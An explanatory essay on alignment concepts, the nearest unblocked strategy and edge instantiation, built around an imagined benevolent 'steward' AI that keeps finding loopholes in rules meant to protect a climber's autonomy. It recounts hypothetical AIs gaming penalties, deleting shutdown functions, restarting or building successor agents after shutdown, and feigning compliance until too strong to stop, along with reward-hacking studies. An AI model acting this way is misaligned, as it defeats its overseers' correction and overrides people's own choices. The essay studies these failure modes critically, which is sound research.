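# Nearest unblocked strategies and edge instantiation in rules that protect human autonomy

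## The benevolent optimizer and the rules it must obey

An AI agent's nearest unblocked strategy is the best action still open to it after a rule has forbidden a better one. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the best-scoring solution to be an extreme case that fits the wording of a goal or rule but misses its intent. Both matter when people try to control a powerful agent by listing what it may not do. The problem remains when the agent's goal is kind, though most discussions assume a careless or hostile one. An agent that wants people to live long and well may be harder to keep out of their lives than one that does not care about them.

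An optimizer is an agent or process that searches among possible actions for the one that scores highest on its objective, the quantity it tries to maximize. Its option space is the set of all actions it can think of and carry out at a given level of ability. A route planner, for example, searches the roads on its map for the quickest journey, and its option space contains only some thousands of routes. A far more capable optimizer with the same objective could also persuade the council to postpone the roadworks, talk other drivers into staying at home, or do things that no traffic engineer has yet imagined.

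A protection is a stated rule that forbids an optimizer from acting on people in a certain way, so that they keep control of their lives. Its purpose is what its writers meant it to secure, which can go well beyond what its words forbid.

### Autonomy and paternalism

Autonomy is a person's ability to run their own life by their own reasons, with real options to choose from. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) similarly defines it as the capacity to determine the course of one's life from one's own motives and without external control. The requirement of real options goes beyond Krook's definition, but someone with only one possible job and one possible home has little control over their life, even if nobody threatens or deceives them. Philosophers who define freedom differently would dispute this requirement.

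*Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good. The usual examples are compulsory seat belts and a doctor who conceals a diagnosis to spare the patient.

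The consent condition covers acting without a person's knowledge as well as acting against their will. Paternalism can therefore happen without open disagreement, and a sufficiently skilful paternalist would seldom provoke any.

Interference is the harder notion to define, as Dworkin admits. He leaves open whether a wife limits her husband's liberty when she hides her sleeping pills because she fears he may kill himself. He has similar trouble with nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave that name to changes in how a choice is presented that predictably alter behaviour while forbidding nothing and leaving incentives roughly as they were. For example, road engineers paint lane lines closer together before a sharp bend so that drivers feel they are going faster and slow down. Dworkin doubts that every nudge interferes with anyone, since a warning on a cigarette packet surely does not.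 For influences that people fail to notice, he considers the narrower claim that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if, were she aware of it, she would reject it and it would stop working on her.

The classic case against paternalism is John Stuart Mill's. Dworkin's *Paternalism*, which predates the encyclopedia entry, starts from Mill's principle of liberty, which holds that "self-protection" is the only end that entitles people to interfere with anyone's liberty of action. Others may stop me if I threaten you, but my own good does not give them the right to stop me from doing something foolish that harms only me. Mill applied this principle to adults of sound mind and reversed the presumption for children. He also made an exception for contracts of slavery, arguing that a person who sells himself uses his freedom to destroy it.

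### Why wanting the best for people is not enough

Suppose an optimizer's objective is healthy years of human life. An action that adds five such years scores five whether or not the person agrees to it, so the objective gives no weight to the person's choice itself.

The optimizer may still have instrumental reasons to respect people's choices. People usually know things about their own lives that outsiders do not, and they resist interference, sometimes in ways that leave them worse off than before. An optimizer that noticed this would often let people choose, as a means to more healthy years. Much of the liberal case against paternalism rests on considerations of this kind. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) distinguishes the liberal argument that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the liberal argument that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whatever its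 results.

The practical argument weakens as the paternalist gets better at telling helpful interference from harmful. As Dworkin explains, if nobody can tell them apart, even someone who cares only about results should want a rule against all interference. If somebody can, and allowing the helpful kind does no further damage, then someone who cares only about results should sometimes interfere. A digital mind that predicts the course of a human life better than the person living it is the sort of agent that could tell the difference.

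Krook argues that people lose skills such as critical thinking as they hand over decisions to more capable machines. If one values those skills, I accept that deciding for people always does further damage. But if the objective is healthy years, the loss matters only to the extent that it makes people's lives shorter or sicker, and under a competent guardian perhaps it would not.

That leaves the value of choosing for oneself. Mill wrote that a man's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", and not because it is the best in itself. In his paper on Mill, Dworkin finds that utilitarian reasoning cannot support a ban as near to absolute as Mill wanted, and that the stronger strand in Mill is the one about free choice. (Dworkin himself thinks that paternalism is justifiable in a significant range of cases.)

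Many philosophers would agree that anyone who really cared about people would count their freedom as part of their good. But an optimizer will do this only if somebody includes autonomy in its objective, and even then it may override people's choices. Suppose the score of an action is H + wA, where H is healthy years, A is some measure of autonomy and w is the number of healthy years that one unit of autonomy is worth. The optimizer will interfere whenever the gain in H exceeds w times the loss in A. A more capable optimizer finds interferences with larger gains, so a weight that protected people last year may fail to protect them this year.

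Krook avoids the exchange rate by assuming that no reward can compensate for a loss of autonomy. He supports the assumption with the "happy slave" of pro-slavery writing in the American South, whose supposed contentment was meant to excuse his captivity. This is an odd example, because Krook goes on to argue that such a person is not truly happy. If losing one's freedom always destroys one's happiness, concern for happiness alone would already condemn slavery. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which Dworkin also mentions, isolates the issue better. A person floats in a tank and seems to have wonderful experiences, yet many people still think that something has gone wrong.

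Some people who build AI systems share this concern. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI that actively supports human flourishing. They warn that such systems can become paternalistic if they conceal their values, push users towards a narrow set of goods, or treat well-being as "a single objective to maximize". They accept guidance that users have authorized in service of their own higher goals, but reject goals that others set on the users' behalf.

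### Two accounts of life beside abler minds

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, shows a benevolent objective carried to its conclusion. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds a new shop full of sleek black machines called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A single brain on a distant planet controls them all.

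The humanoids begin politely. They offer free trials, deposit money at the bank, and ask owners to sign over their property in exchange for service. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work, and the bank stops lending to Underhill's business because it now has no future. When Underhill tells a humanoid that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, it answers that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, since it is "no longer necessary for men to care for themselves". He drives home angry and runs a red light. A humanoid stops him but does not punish him. It explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings, and that police will be unnecessary once every person is "completely supervised".

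The machines' supervision grows until they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of *The Humanoids*. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the story, they operate on the brains of people who find this frustrating, removing the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebellion. The humanoids' motto includes "obey", but they obey only when doing so does not conflict with guarding people. The novelette is not evidence of how real machines will behave, but it clearly illustrates an objective without malice, pursued by agents with no reason to stop.

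Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask instead what people and digital minds would owe one another. They think that a humanlike digital mind could run at least thousands of times faster than a human brain, and that software copies easily, so such minds could soon outnumber people. A mind running a thousand times faster would have about nineteen years of thinking time in a week. Some of these minds might be what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, which draw far more well-being than a human can from the same resources, or super-patients, whose moral status exceeds ours. On a simple utilitarian view, humans should then give them everything.

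Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise. Giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% would be about 99.99% as good by total utilitarian standards as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. Shulman and Bostrom think the difficulty is maintaining the arrangement when digital minds outnumber and outpace its human beneficiaries. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it.

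That proposal secures people a share of the wealth, but it does not by itself secure them control over their own lives. A devoted digital guardian, such as the steward, could manage the human 0.01% superbly without consulting anyone.

### The steward, Ana and five protections

The steward is an imaginary digital mind, far more capable than people at prediction, engineering and persuasion. Its objective is healthy years of human life. It has no hidden agenda, and it does not want power for its own sake.

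Ana is a competent adult who climbs alone in winter. She has read the accident reports and knows roughly how risky it is. Her climbing endangers hardly anyone else, because the steward can send machines to rescue her. Suppose the steward expects her to have 38 more healthy years if she keeps climbing and 41 if she stops. These figures are invented, but any positive gap would work as well.

Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalists, who interfere only when people choose means that defeat their own ends, from strong paternalists, who also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. Ana wants hard, solitary days on a mountain and accepts the risks, and her means suit those ends. To stop her for her own good, the steward would have to be a strong paternalist.

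Its makers have foreseen this and given it five protections to obey.

- R1: no force or threats. Its purpose is that what Ana does with her body and her time should follow from her own decision, and not from someone else's power to hurt or hold her.
- R2: no overriding an explicit refusal. Its purpose is to give Ana the last word on what others do to her or for her. R2 lapses in an emergency, or when the person lacks capacity, meaning that she cannot understand or weigh the decision in front of her.
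- R3: no false statements. Its purpose is that Ana should decide on the basis of a true picture of her situation.
- R4: no removing an option from anyone. Its purpose is that people should have real alternatives, including ones the steward thinks unwise.
- R5: no direct alteration of a brain or its values. Its purpose is that the reasons Ana acts on should be her own.

R1 and R3 deal with force and lying, which Dworkin calls the main instruments of paternalistic interference. Force and lying need separate rules because they work differently. Coercion makes the consequences of a choice worse, and the victim can see this. Many lies make an option harder to take without making its consequences worse, and they hide the difficulty from the person affected.

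The lapse in R2 follows an example of Mill's. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and he speaks only Japanese, so nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him go. The lapse covers people in his position, or a climber lying unconscious in the snow, until they can speak for themselves.

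R5 guards against manipulation that the other four rules could miss. In the 2014 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dworkin describes manipulation as interference with a person's capacity to make decisions, rather than with the choices themselves. Altering a brain is the extreme form. If Ana's wish to climb were deleted, she would refuse nothing and hear no lies, and the mountain would still be there to climb, so the other rules might not apply. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a related worry about designing the preferences of new digital minds with methods that "entirely bypass the controlled subject's own mind and volition". They think the worry may be milder for digital minds, partly because their designers might avoid leaving suppressed desires underneath the engineered ones. Nobody could promise Ana that her wish to climb would not remain in suppressed form.

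All five rules remove actions from the steward's option space but leave its objective unchanged. With all of them in force, the steward still expects three more healthy years for Ana if she gives up winter climbing, and it keeps looking for a way to get them.

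## How a blocked optimizer moves to the next permitted option

When a rule forbids the steward's best plan, the steward moves to the best plan still allowed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described this pattern in his 2015 article *Nearest unblocked strategy* for Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment. He was criticizing attempts to correct an AI by adding a penalty for each bad plan as it turns up.

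### A goal of happiness and six patches

Yudkowsky supposes that programmers manage to give an AI the goal of human happiness, understood as a state of people's brains. At first it organizes files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are pleased and give it more computing power. Its options now include giving people heroin, and it starts planning to do so.

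The programmers read the plan in time and add a penalty of 100 points for any event in which the AI gives humans heroin. The AI, now slightly smarter, plans to give them cocaine instead. The programmers penalize the drugs on the schedule of prohibited drugs, and the AI considers researching a new drug that isn't listed. With some effort, the programmers define a category that covers the AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, so the AI plans to have a separate machine do it. They extend the penalty to machines, and the AI plans to pay humans to do it. They then penalize giving people such drugs without consent, whoever does it, while trying not to shut down the beneficial parts of psychiatric hospitals. The AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily, and the programmers penalize that too.

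Each of these penalties is a patch, a rule or penalty that someone adds to exclude a bad action after noticing it. After the sixth patch, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. It becomes more capable until nobody can edit it against its will. Then it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extremely high levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment favors the programmers, who can read the AI's plans and edit its goal without deception or resistance until the very end. They still fail because their patches describe drugs, methods of delivery and consent, while the AI is pursuing the brain state that all its plans produce. After the sixth patch, the AI behaves well for a while, but only because it has not yet thought of anything that scores higher, which the programmers cannot learn by watching it.

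### When patches fail and when they work

Yudkowsky does not claim that patches always fail. He expects the pattern to recur under three conditions.

An AI moves to the next permitted option only if it chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which a close substitute can meet the same criterion as the blocked action. For example, if heroin would achieve the goal, cocaine may achieve it too. A machine that follows a fixed procedure will not look for a substitute when someone forbids one of the steps.

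*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much the strength of the search matters. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to train a language model to earn high scores under simulated regulations. Whenever a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the simulation added a rule to close it. They built 32 of the simulations from real regulations, leaving out amendments that had later closed known loopholes. The trained model's plans rediscovered 61% of those loopholes. The same model without this training, prompted repeatedly with its own growing list of patches, rediscovered 43%. However, a single large batch of answers from the untrained model, with no patches, reached 54%, so training helped, but much of the result did not depend on it.

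The second condition is that the search takes place in a rich domain. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *rich domain* defines richness relative to our own intelligence. A domain is rich to the extent that its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies and its known mechanics don't let us easily rule out particular outcomes.

Tic-tac-toe, considered purely as a game of logic, is not a rich domain. Suppose a player's objective is patched to forbid the centre square. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three, and each side square on two. Anyone can check that none of the other eight squares can replace the centre, so the patch works permanently.

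Real games can also be won by means outside the rules. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win an in-person chess game, such as bribing the opponent with candy, drugging him, switching pieces while he looks away, or sabotaging the cameras to make him look like a cheater. A list of forbidden tricks would have to anticipate all of them. The steward is dealing with Ana's whole life, which is at least as rich a domain as a chess match.

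The last condition is that the AI lacks a complete account of what people value in the domain. Chess programs do not need endless patches, even though nobody can list every bad move, because a program can have an exact definition of a won position. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary early program that, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that move, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

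He argues that it is hard to give a complete account of human values because simple words can stand for complicated concepts. The set of molecules we call "poisonous" has a very complicated boundary, and "interfering with Ana's life" is presumably no simpler. Language models have become much better at using such words since 2015, so an optimizer today might learn a good approximation of the concept. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why a good approximation may not be enough. If an AI has learned to value both honesty and making as much money as possible, and its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways of making money will probably find some that it counts as honest and we do not.

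Penalties can work when the people imposing them can recognize bad behaviour in general, not only the forms they have already seen. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for studying how language models learn to cheat on their rewards, applied a flat penalty whenever cheating was detected. Cheating fell below 20%, and performance on the real task kept improving. For one model, larger penalties also reduced cheating on tasks outside its training, from 38% to 15% on one set of coding problems and from 14% to 3% on another. But these penalties required access during training to the true reward or another sign of whether the model had cheated. The steward's makers have no comparable signal for whether it has interfered with Ana's life.

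### The formula, and Ana's four bans

Let A be the option space, F the set of actions that the rules forbid, and U(a) the score of an action a on the optimizer's objective. The optimizer chooses

a* = argmax U(a), over all a in A \ F

which means the highest-scoring action in the option space minus the forbidden set. When F excludes an action that would have scored higher, a* is the nearest unblocked strategy.

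Suppose the steward has thought of five things to do about Ana's climbing, and its makers add rules only as they need them. The invented scores below count all the healthy years each option would add, for Ana and everyone else, so some exceed the three that Ana would gain by giving up winter climbing. Closing the mountain would also keep other climbers safe, and confining Ana would also keep her off the roads and have her eat what the steward serves.

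| Option | Expected healthy years gained | Ban that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Confine Ana | 6.0 | R1, no force or threats |
| Close the mountain | 5.5 | R4, no removing an option |
| Require a permit, with a 14-month wait | 5.3 | New ban on delaying people's choices |
| Show Ana true accident reports and nothing else | 4.1 | New ban on one-sided selections of facts |
| Give Ana a free beacon and rescue cover | 2.0 | None |

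With no rules, the steward confines Ana. R1 forbids force, so the steward closes the mountain. R4 forbids removing options, so the steward keeps the mountain open but requires a permit that takes 14 months to get. When the makers ban delays, the steward shows Ana true reports of climbing accidents and nothing about the climbs that went well. The steward gives Ana a beacon and lets her climb when she likes only after the makers add a fourth ban, on one-sided selections of facts.

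(R4 would have covered confinement as well, so makers who thought of it first could have managed with three bans. The exact number depends on how they divide up the rules.)

When a ban lowers an optimizer's score only slightly, the optimizer has usually found another option with nearly the same effect. R1 lowers the steward's score by half a year and R4 by only a fifth of a year. The two new bans lower it by 1.2 and 2.1 years, and the larger drop comes when the steward finally has to let Ana climb.

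A ban also has no effect until it covers the option the optimizer currently ranks highest. If the makers had first forbidden one-sided reports, the steward would have kept confining Ana, and they could not have learned from its behaviour whether the rule was well written.

In Yudkowsky's version, the AI has preferences U_i on round i, and its best available plan is X_i. The programmers dislike X_i and add a penalty P_i, changing the preferences to U_(i+1). The AI then settles on something acceptable until it gains more options and finds X_(i+1), which is very similar to X_i and differs from it only enough to escape P_i.

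A penalty works like a ban if it is larger than the gap between the best option and the next. Confinement leads by 0.5, so a penalty of 0.4 would lower its score to 5.6 and still leave Ana confined. Any penalty above 0.5, even 100, would make the steward close the mountain instead. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Multiplying the negative scoring terms in their simulated regulations by factors of up to 20 delayed the model's first successful loophole but had little effect on the share of known loopholes it eventually found.

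### Near in score and near in kind

"Nearest" can mean closest in score or most similar in kind. The formula guarantees that the optimizer moves to the permitted action closest in score to the blocked one. Yudkowsky's story suggests that the new action will also be similar in kind, as cocaine is to heroin, but the formula does not guarantee this.

The highest-scoring action still permitted is usually similar to the banned one, because the optimizer scores actions by their consequences and similar actions tend to have similar consequences. The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argues that the banned action probably scored well, since the AI was attempting it in the first place. Other high-scoring actions are therefore probably similar to it.

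How close two options are depends on what one compares. The first four options in the table gain most of their years in the same way, by keeping people off the mountain, even though a locked door and a folder of accident reports look very different. The makers' bans on force, closure, delay and selection each remove one way of keeping Ana off the mountain, but the steward has as much incentive as before to find another.

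Liu and colleagues saw this kind of resemblance when they extended five simulations from 10 rounds of patching to 100. The best scores came early in most of them, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit and not how it worked, so later plans with low scores often kept the same exploit while looking more compliant with the patches' wording. A language model simulated the institutions and judged the plans, so Liu and colleagues present this as evidence for a mechanism and make no claim about how much damage it does in the real world.

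An older case is EURISKO, a program that learned rules of thumb by experiment. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, used it to design fleets for a 1981 tournament of the war game Traveller. He reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also included a tiny ship that hardly anything could hit, so that a losing side could withdraw its other ships, repair them and start the battle again.

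The fleet won, and the organizers changed the rules to remove the oddities it had exploited. They banned repairs, for example, which made the tiny ship nearly worthless. EURISKO then designed a new fleet, mostly very fast ships with no armour, and won again in 1982.

The second fleet's design was almost the opposite of the first's. The new rules had changed which designs scored well across the whole game, so the best permitted design was very different from the banned one. Most of the program's general rules of thumb about the game survived the change, though many of its best designs did not. The case does not cleanly show what a machine does when blocked, because Lenat sorted through the program's ideas every morning and put the credit at about 60% his and 40% EURISKO's. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that even 40% is too much credit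 for the program. Still, anyone who patches a rule and then watches only for plans similar to the last bad one could miss a very different plan that wins.

### Why the count of bans never settles

After four bans, the steward is handing out beacons. Suppose it then gets better at predicting people and thinks of a sixth option. Whenever the forecast promises a clear winter weekend, it arranges an invitation that Ana would hate to miss, such as a visit from an old friend or a concert by her favourite band. It does the same for other winter climbers. The steward uses no force and tells no lies, the mountain stays open all year, and Ana is free to decline. The option scores 5.2, so the steward switches from beacons to invitations.

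After a fifth ban, the steward would go back to the beacon until it thought of something else. If each ban removes one bad action, the makers need as many bans as there are bad actions that score above the best harmless one. That number depends on the steward's options, which its makers cannot list and which increase with its ability. A broader ban removes many bad actions at once, but in a rich domain the makers cannot be sure that it covers every bad action that scores above 2.0.

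Harmless options also improve with ability. Better beacons and faster rescue machines might raise the score of the last option in the table from 2.0 to 5.4. It would then score higher than the permit, the reports and the invitations, and R1 and R4 would be enough. But the steward can combine options, for example by giving Ana the better beacon and also filling her clear weekends. As long as climbing with the beacon still takes away some healthy years, the combination scores higher than the beacon alone. Only equipment that removed all the danger from winter climbing would remove the reason to interfere.

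The makers also need to be able to add the next ban. Every ban so far has lowered the steward's score, which has fallen from 6.0 to 2.0, so the steward has a reason to prevent further ones. The makers could forbid that, but the new rule would also leave similar options permitted. Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes programmers who give an AI a function that shuts it down, which the AI later deletes because it can achieve more while running. They penalize deleting the function or preventing it from working, so the AI adds code that restarts it after the shutdown. They penalize running after a shutdown, so it builds a separate agent to continue its work while it is technically off. The article warns that anything people had to patch until it worked at one level of ability will probably break at a much higher one.

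A person would understand what the makers wanted after one or two bans. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, is given a rule against breaking white vases, and then breaks a blue one. The post proposes that the robot treat such rules as examples and infer the general rule behind them, presumably not to break any vases. Its author later commented that they no longer really agreed with the post.

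One commenter thought that this kind of learning would work when the intended rule is simpler than the unintended one, as "break no vases" is simpler than "break no white vases". When the unintended rule is simpler, learning fails badly. The steward's four bans fit the rules "leave people's choices alone" and "avoid whatever the makers notice" equally well.

### Would anybody build such a machine?

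Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, responded in a comment on Arbital's article about blocked strategies. He found the concern basically sensible but thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a system that maximizes something and excludes bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, "because that looks totally doomed". He took the problem as an argument against giving an AI an explicit, directly defined goal. He thought such designs would fail for many other reasons too, and he expected reasonable people to work mostly on better ones. He also suggested that an AI researcher who dismisses the problem may only mean that sophisticated systems will not be agents with explicit goals.

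Yudkowsky answered that he had trouble finding a sharp disagreement with Christiano. His best guess was that they disagreed about whether advanced agents will be consequentialists, or will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Yudkowsky thought they would, and expected Christiano to disagree because of approval agents, which choose the actions their overseer would approve of instead of pursuing an outcome. He bet that approval agents would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the design in more detail. He promised to clarify in the article that the problem arises from consequentialism or maximizing, in a rich domain where nobody can write human values down precisely.

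Suppose the steward's makers replaced its goal of healthy years with their own approval, and it searched every possible action for the one they would rate highest. It might then give them a selection of true, flattering reports about its work, much as it gave Ana a selection of true, frightening ones. An approval agent that did roughly what its overseers would endorse, without searching so widely, would be much safer. The exchange does not settle the details that determine which of these a real approval agent would resemble.

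Christiano was right that nobody is building Yudkowsky's happiness machine, but his expectation that developers would avoid patching looks weaker. According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), researchers have mostly treated cheating on rewards as an engineering problem. They discover a trick, patch the reward model and repeat. After each fix, new tricks tend to appear in places nobody was monitoring, much as happens when banks look for gaps in financial regulation. These developers are patching learned models of what people want rather than adding prohibitions to a crude goal, but the cycle is the same as in Yudkowsky's story.

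Yudkowsky preferred an AI that works within a set of actions people have approved, rather than one that may do anything its makers have not yet thought to forbid. He and Christiano were close on this, since neither would have built the steward, which has an explicit objective and a list of prohibitions.

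## Why the best permitted option is often an extreme one

The steward's permit for winter climbers took 14 months to get. Ana might have put up with a two-week permit process, but it would have added fewer healthy years. When the rules allow a kind of action, an optimizer has a reason to keep pushing it further as long as the score rises. Anyone who agreed to permits probably expected a wait closer to two weeks.

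Yudkowsky named this tendency in his Arbital article *Edge instantiation*. His hypothesis about highly capable agents is that, for most goals people could write down or teach to a machine, the highest-scoring solution will lie at an extreme edge of the space of solutions. He claims that the problem resists most simple patches, but does not claim that it is unsolvable.

### Tiny smiles and a flooded workshop

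In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed superintelligent machines that would learn to recognize human happiness, partly from facial expressions, and would earn reward by producing it. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful enough machine with the goal of producing smiles would fill all the space it could reach with molecular smiley faces. Smaller smiles take less material, so the machine can make the most smiles by making each one as small as possible. A machine that picked at random among all the things that count as smiles might pick an ordinary one, but we should expect a machine that maximizes the number of smiles to pick an extreme one.

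Hibbard replied that a machine able to do this would also recognize faces better than people do, and would not mistake a molecule for a smile. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) stood by that reply but admitted a different mistake. He had since restated the goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction", and he now thought an AI would earn its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. This is a better warning than the smiley faces because it doesn't depend on the machine misidentifying anything. The people really would be satisfied, but Hibbard's goal put no limit on how far the machine could change them first.

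Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses a broader term, perverse instantiation, for meeting a stated goal in a way that turns out badly for the people who stated it. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes two of Bostrom's examples. Given the goal "make us smile", the machine paralyses human facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. Given "make us happy", it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. According to a commentary on *Superintelligence* from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom also considers an obvious patch, a ban on interfering directly with facial muscles, but the machine could then stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Yudkowsky classes edge instantiation, the claim that maximizing tends to steer towards such bad outcomes, as a special case of perverse instantiation.

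According to the IEET commentary, Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine might know what we meant, but that this knowledge would not change its goal. It would still be trying to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant by those words. It might study their meaning only to pass inspection until it was too strong for them to stop. The steward, too, presumably understands why R4 exists, but its objective gives it no reason to serve R4's purpose.

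Yudkowsky's other example comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells a machine to add water to a cauldron, meaning about four buckets. If the machine's score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so it floods the workplace. Suppose its owner foresees this and forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. Its score still rises with every bucket, so it moves less than 50 kilograms itself and builds other machines, which build more machines and flood the workplace.

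### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If we care about one of those, the solution may be very bad for us. In the smile example, the objective depends on the number of faces but not on their size.

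Yudkowsky applies this to the steward's line of work: "optimizing for as much human safety as possible will drive human freedom to zero".

This is a little too strong, because a variable that doesn't affect the score could end up anywhere. A safety maximizer reduces freedom because people use it to take risks, such as climbing mountains, driving at night and refusing medicine. It gains nothing by stopping them from choosing a hat, unless forbidding all choices is easier than checking which ones are dangerous.

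In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of Russell's remark. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so giving up a little of any attribute makes room for a little more of any other. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then keeps increasing its score until it reaches the maximum, or forever if there is no maximum.

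Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources on an attribute that its objective includes. This would raise the robot's score, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising, and it need not be bad, since the floors might be comfortable or the gains elsewhere might outweigh the losses. Their second theorem covers the cases where it is bad. Under one condition, pursuing any incomplete objective will eventually push the person's utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The condition, loosely, is that moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical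 assumptions, this holds, for example, when each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses up, as the person gets more of it. If the condition fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete objective forever while the person's utility keeps returning to a decent level.

They illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts for users. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designer puts only ad revenue and engagement quality into the objective.

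Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. (These starting values are invented.) As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four stand at 5. But the system's own score counts only revenue and engagement, so it is 10 at this point and can still rise to 14.1. The system therefore continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the early results would have looked good to anyone evaluating the system.

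The floors in this model are facts about the world, but a rule can also set a floor by requiring that Ana keep at least a certain amount of something. If her having more than that amount competes with healthy years, the first theorem predicts that she will get exactly the minimum.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions, above all that every attribute competes with every other. Ana's choice of hat does not compete with her health, so the theorems do not cover that choice. Even very slight competition is enough, though, because the robot in the proof takes any gain, however small. Ana's privacy, travel and leisure all take time and materials that a powerful steward could use for medicine.

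An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something it should not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about a simple case. Reaching the real goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that gives little. If a faulty objective also gives M/20 for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, and M is large enough, the agent scores best by staying in the intermediate state. A small bonus for every day that Ana avoids danger could have the same effect. The makers might see safe days as a means to a long and full life, while the steward kept her safe but never helped her live fully.

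### Ten pursuits and two limits

R4 forbids the steward to remove an option, so its makers have to decide how much restriction counts as removal. Suppose Ana has ten risky pursuits besides winter climbing, such as motorcycling and cave diving. Blocking any one of them completely would add half a year of healthy life, so blocking all ten would add five years. A pursuit's accessibility is the share of her present opportunities for it that she still has. The gain from restricting a pursuit is proportional to the accessibility the steward takes away. These figures are invented.

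The makers decide that no pursuit may lose more than 90% of its accessibility. They are picturing a rare emergency, such as a flood that closes the caves for most of a year. But each 10% of Ana's motorcycling that the steward takes away adds 0.05 healthy years, so it has no reason to stop before it reaches the limit. It takes exactly 90% from all ten pursuits, which leaves Ana one day of riding for every ten she could have had, and gains 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5 of the possible 5 years.

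The makers instead require the ten pursuits to keep an average accessibility of at least 50%. If all ten were equally dangerous, it would not matter how the steward spread the restrictions. But suppose that blocking the most dangerous one gains 0.95 years, the next 0.85, and so on down to 0.05, for the same total of 5 years. Halving access to every pursuit would gain 2.5 years. Closing the five most dangerous and leaving the other five fully open also keeps the average at 50%, but gains 3.75 years. The steward therefore closes those five, which may well be the ones Ana would miss most.

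| Rule | What the steward does | Healthy years gained |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Blocks all ten pursuits | 5.0 |
| No pursuit may lose more than 90% | Takes 90% from each | 4.5 |
| Average accessibility at least 50% | Closes the five most dangerous | 3.75 |
| Both limits together | Takes 90% from the five most dangerous and 50% from the sixth | 3.6 |

The total gain here is a linear function of the restrictions, so over a region with flat sides it always reaches its largest value at a corner, where as many limits as possible are exactly met. A limit its writers meant as a rare worst case therefore becomes the normal level. The makers should only choose a limit they would be content to see Ana live with every day.

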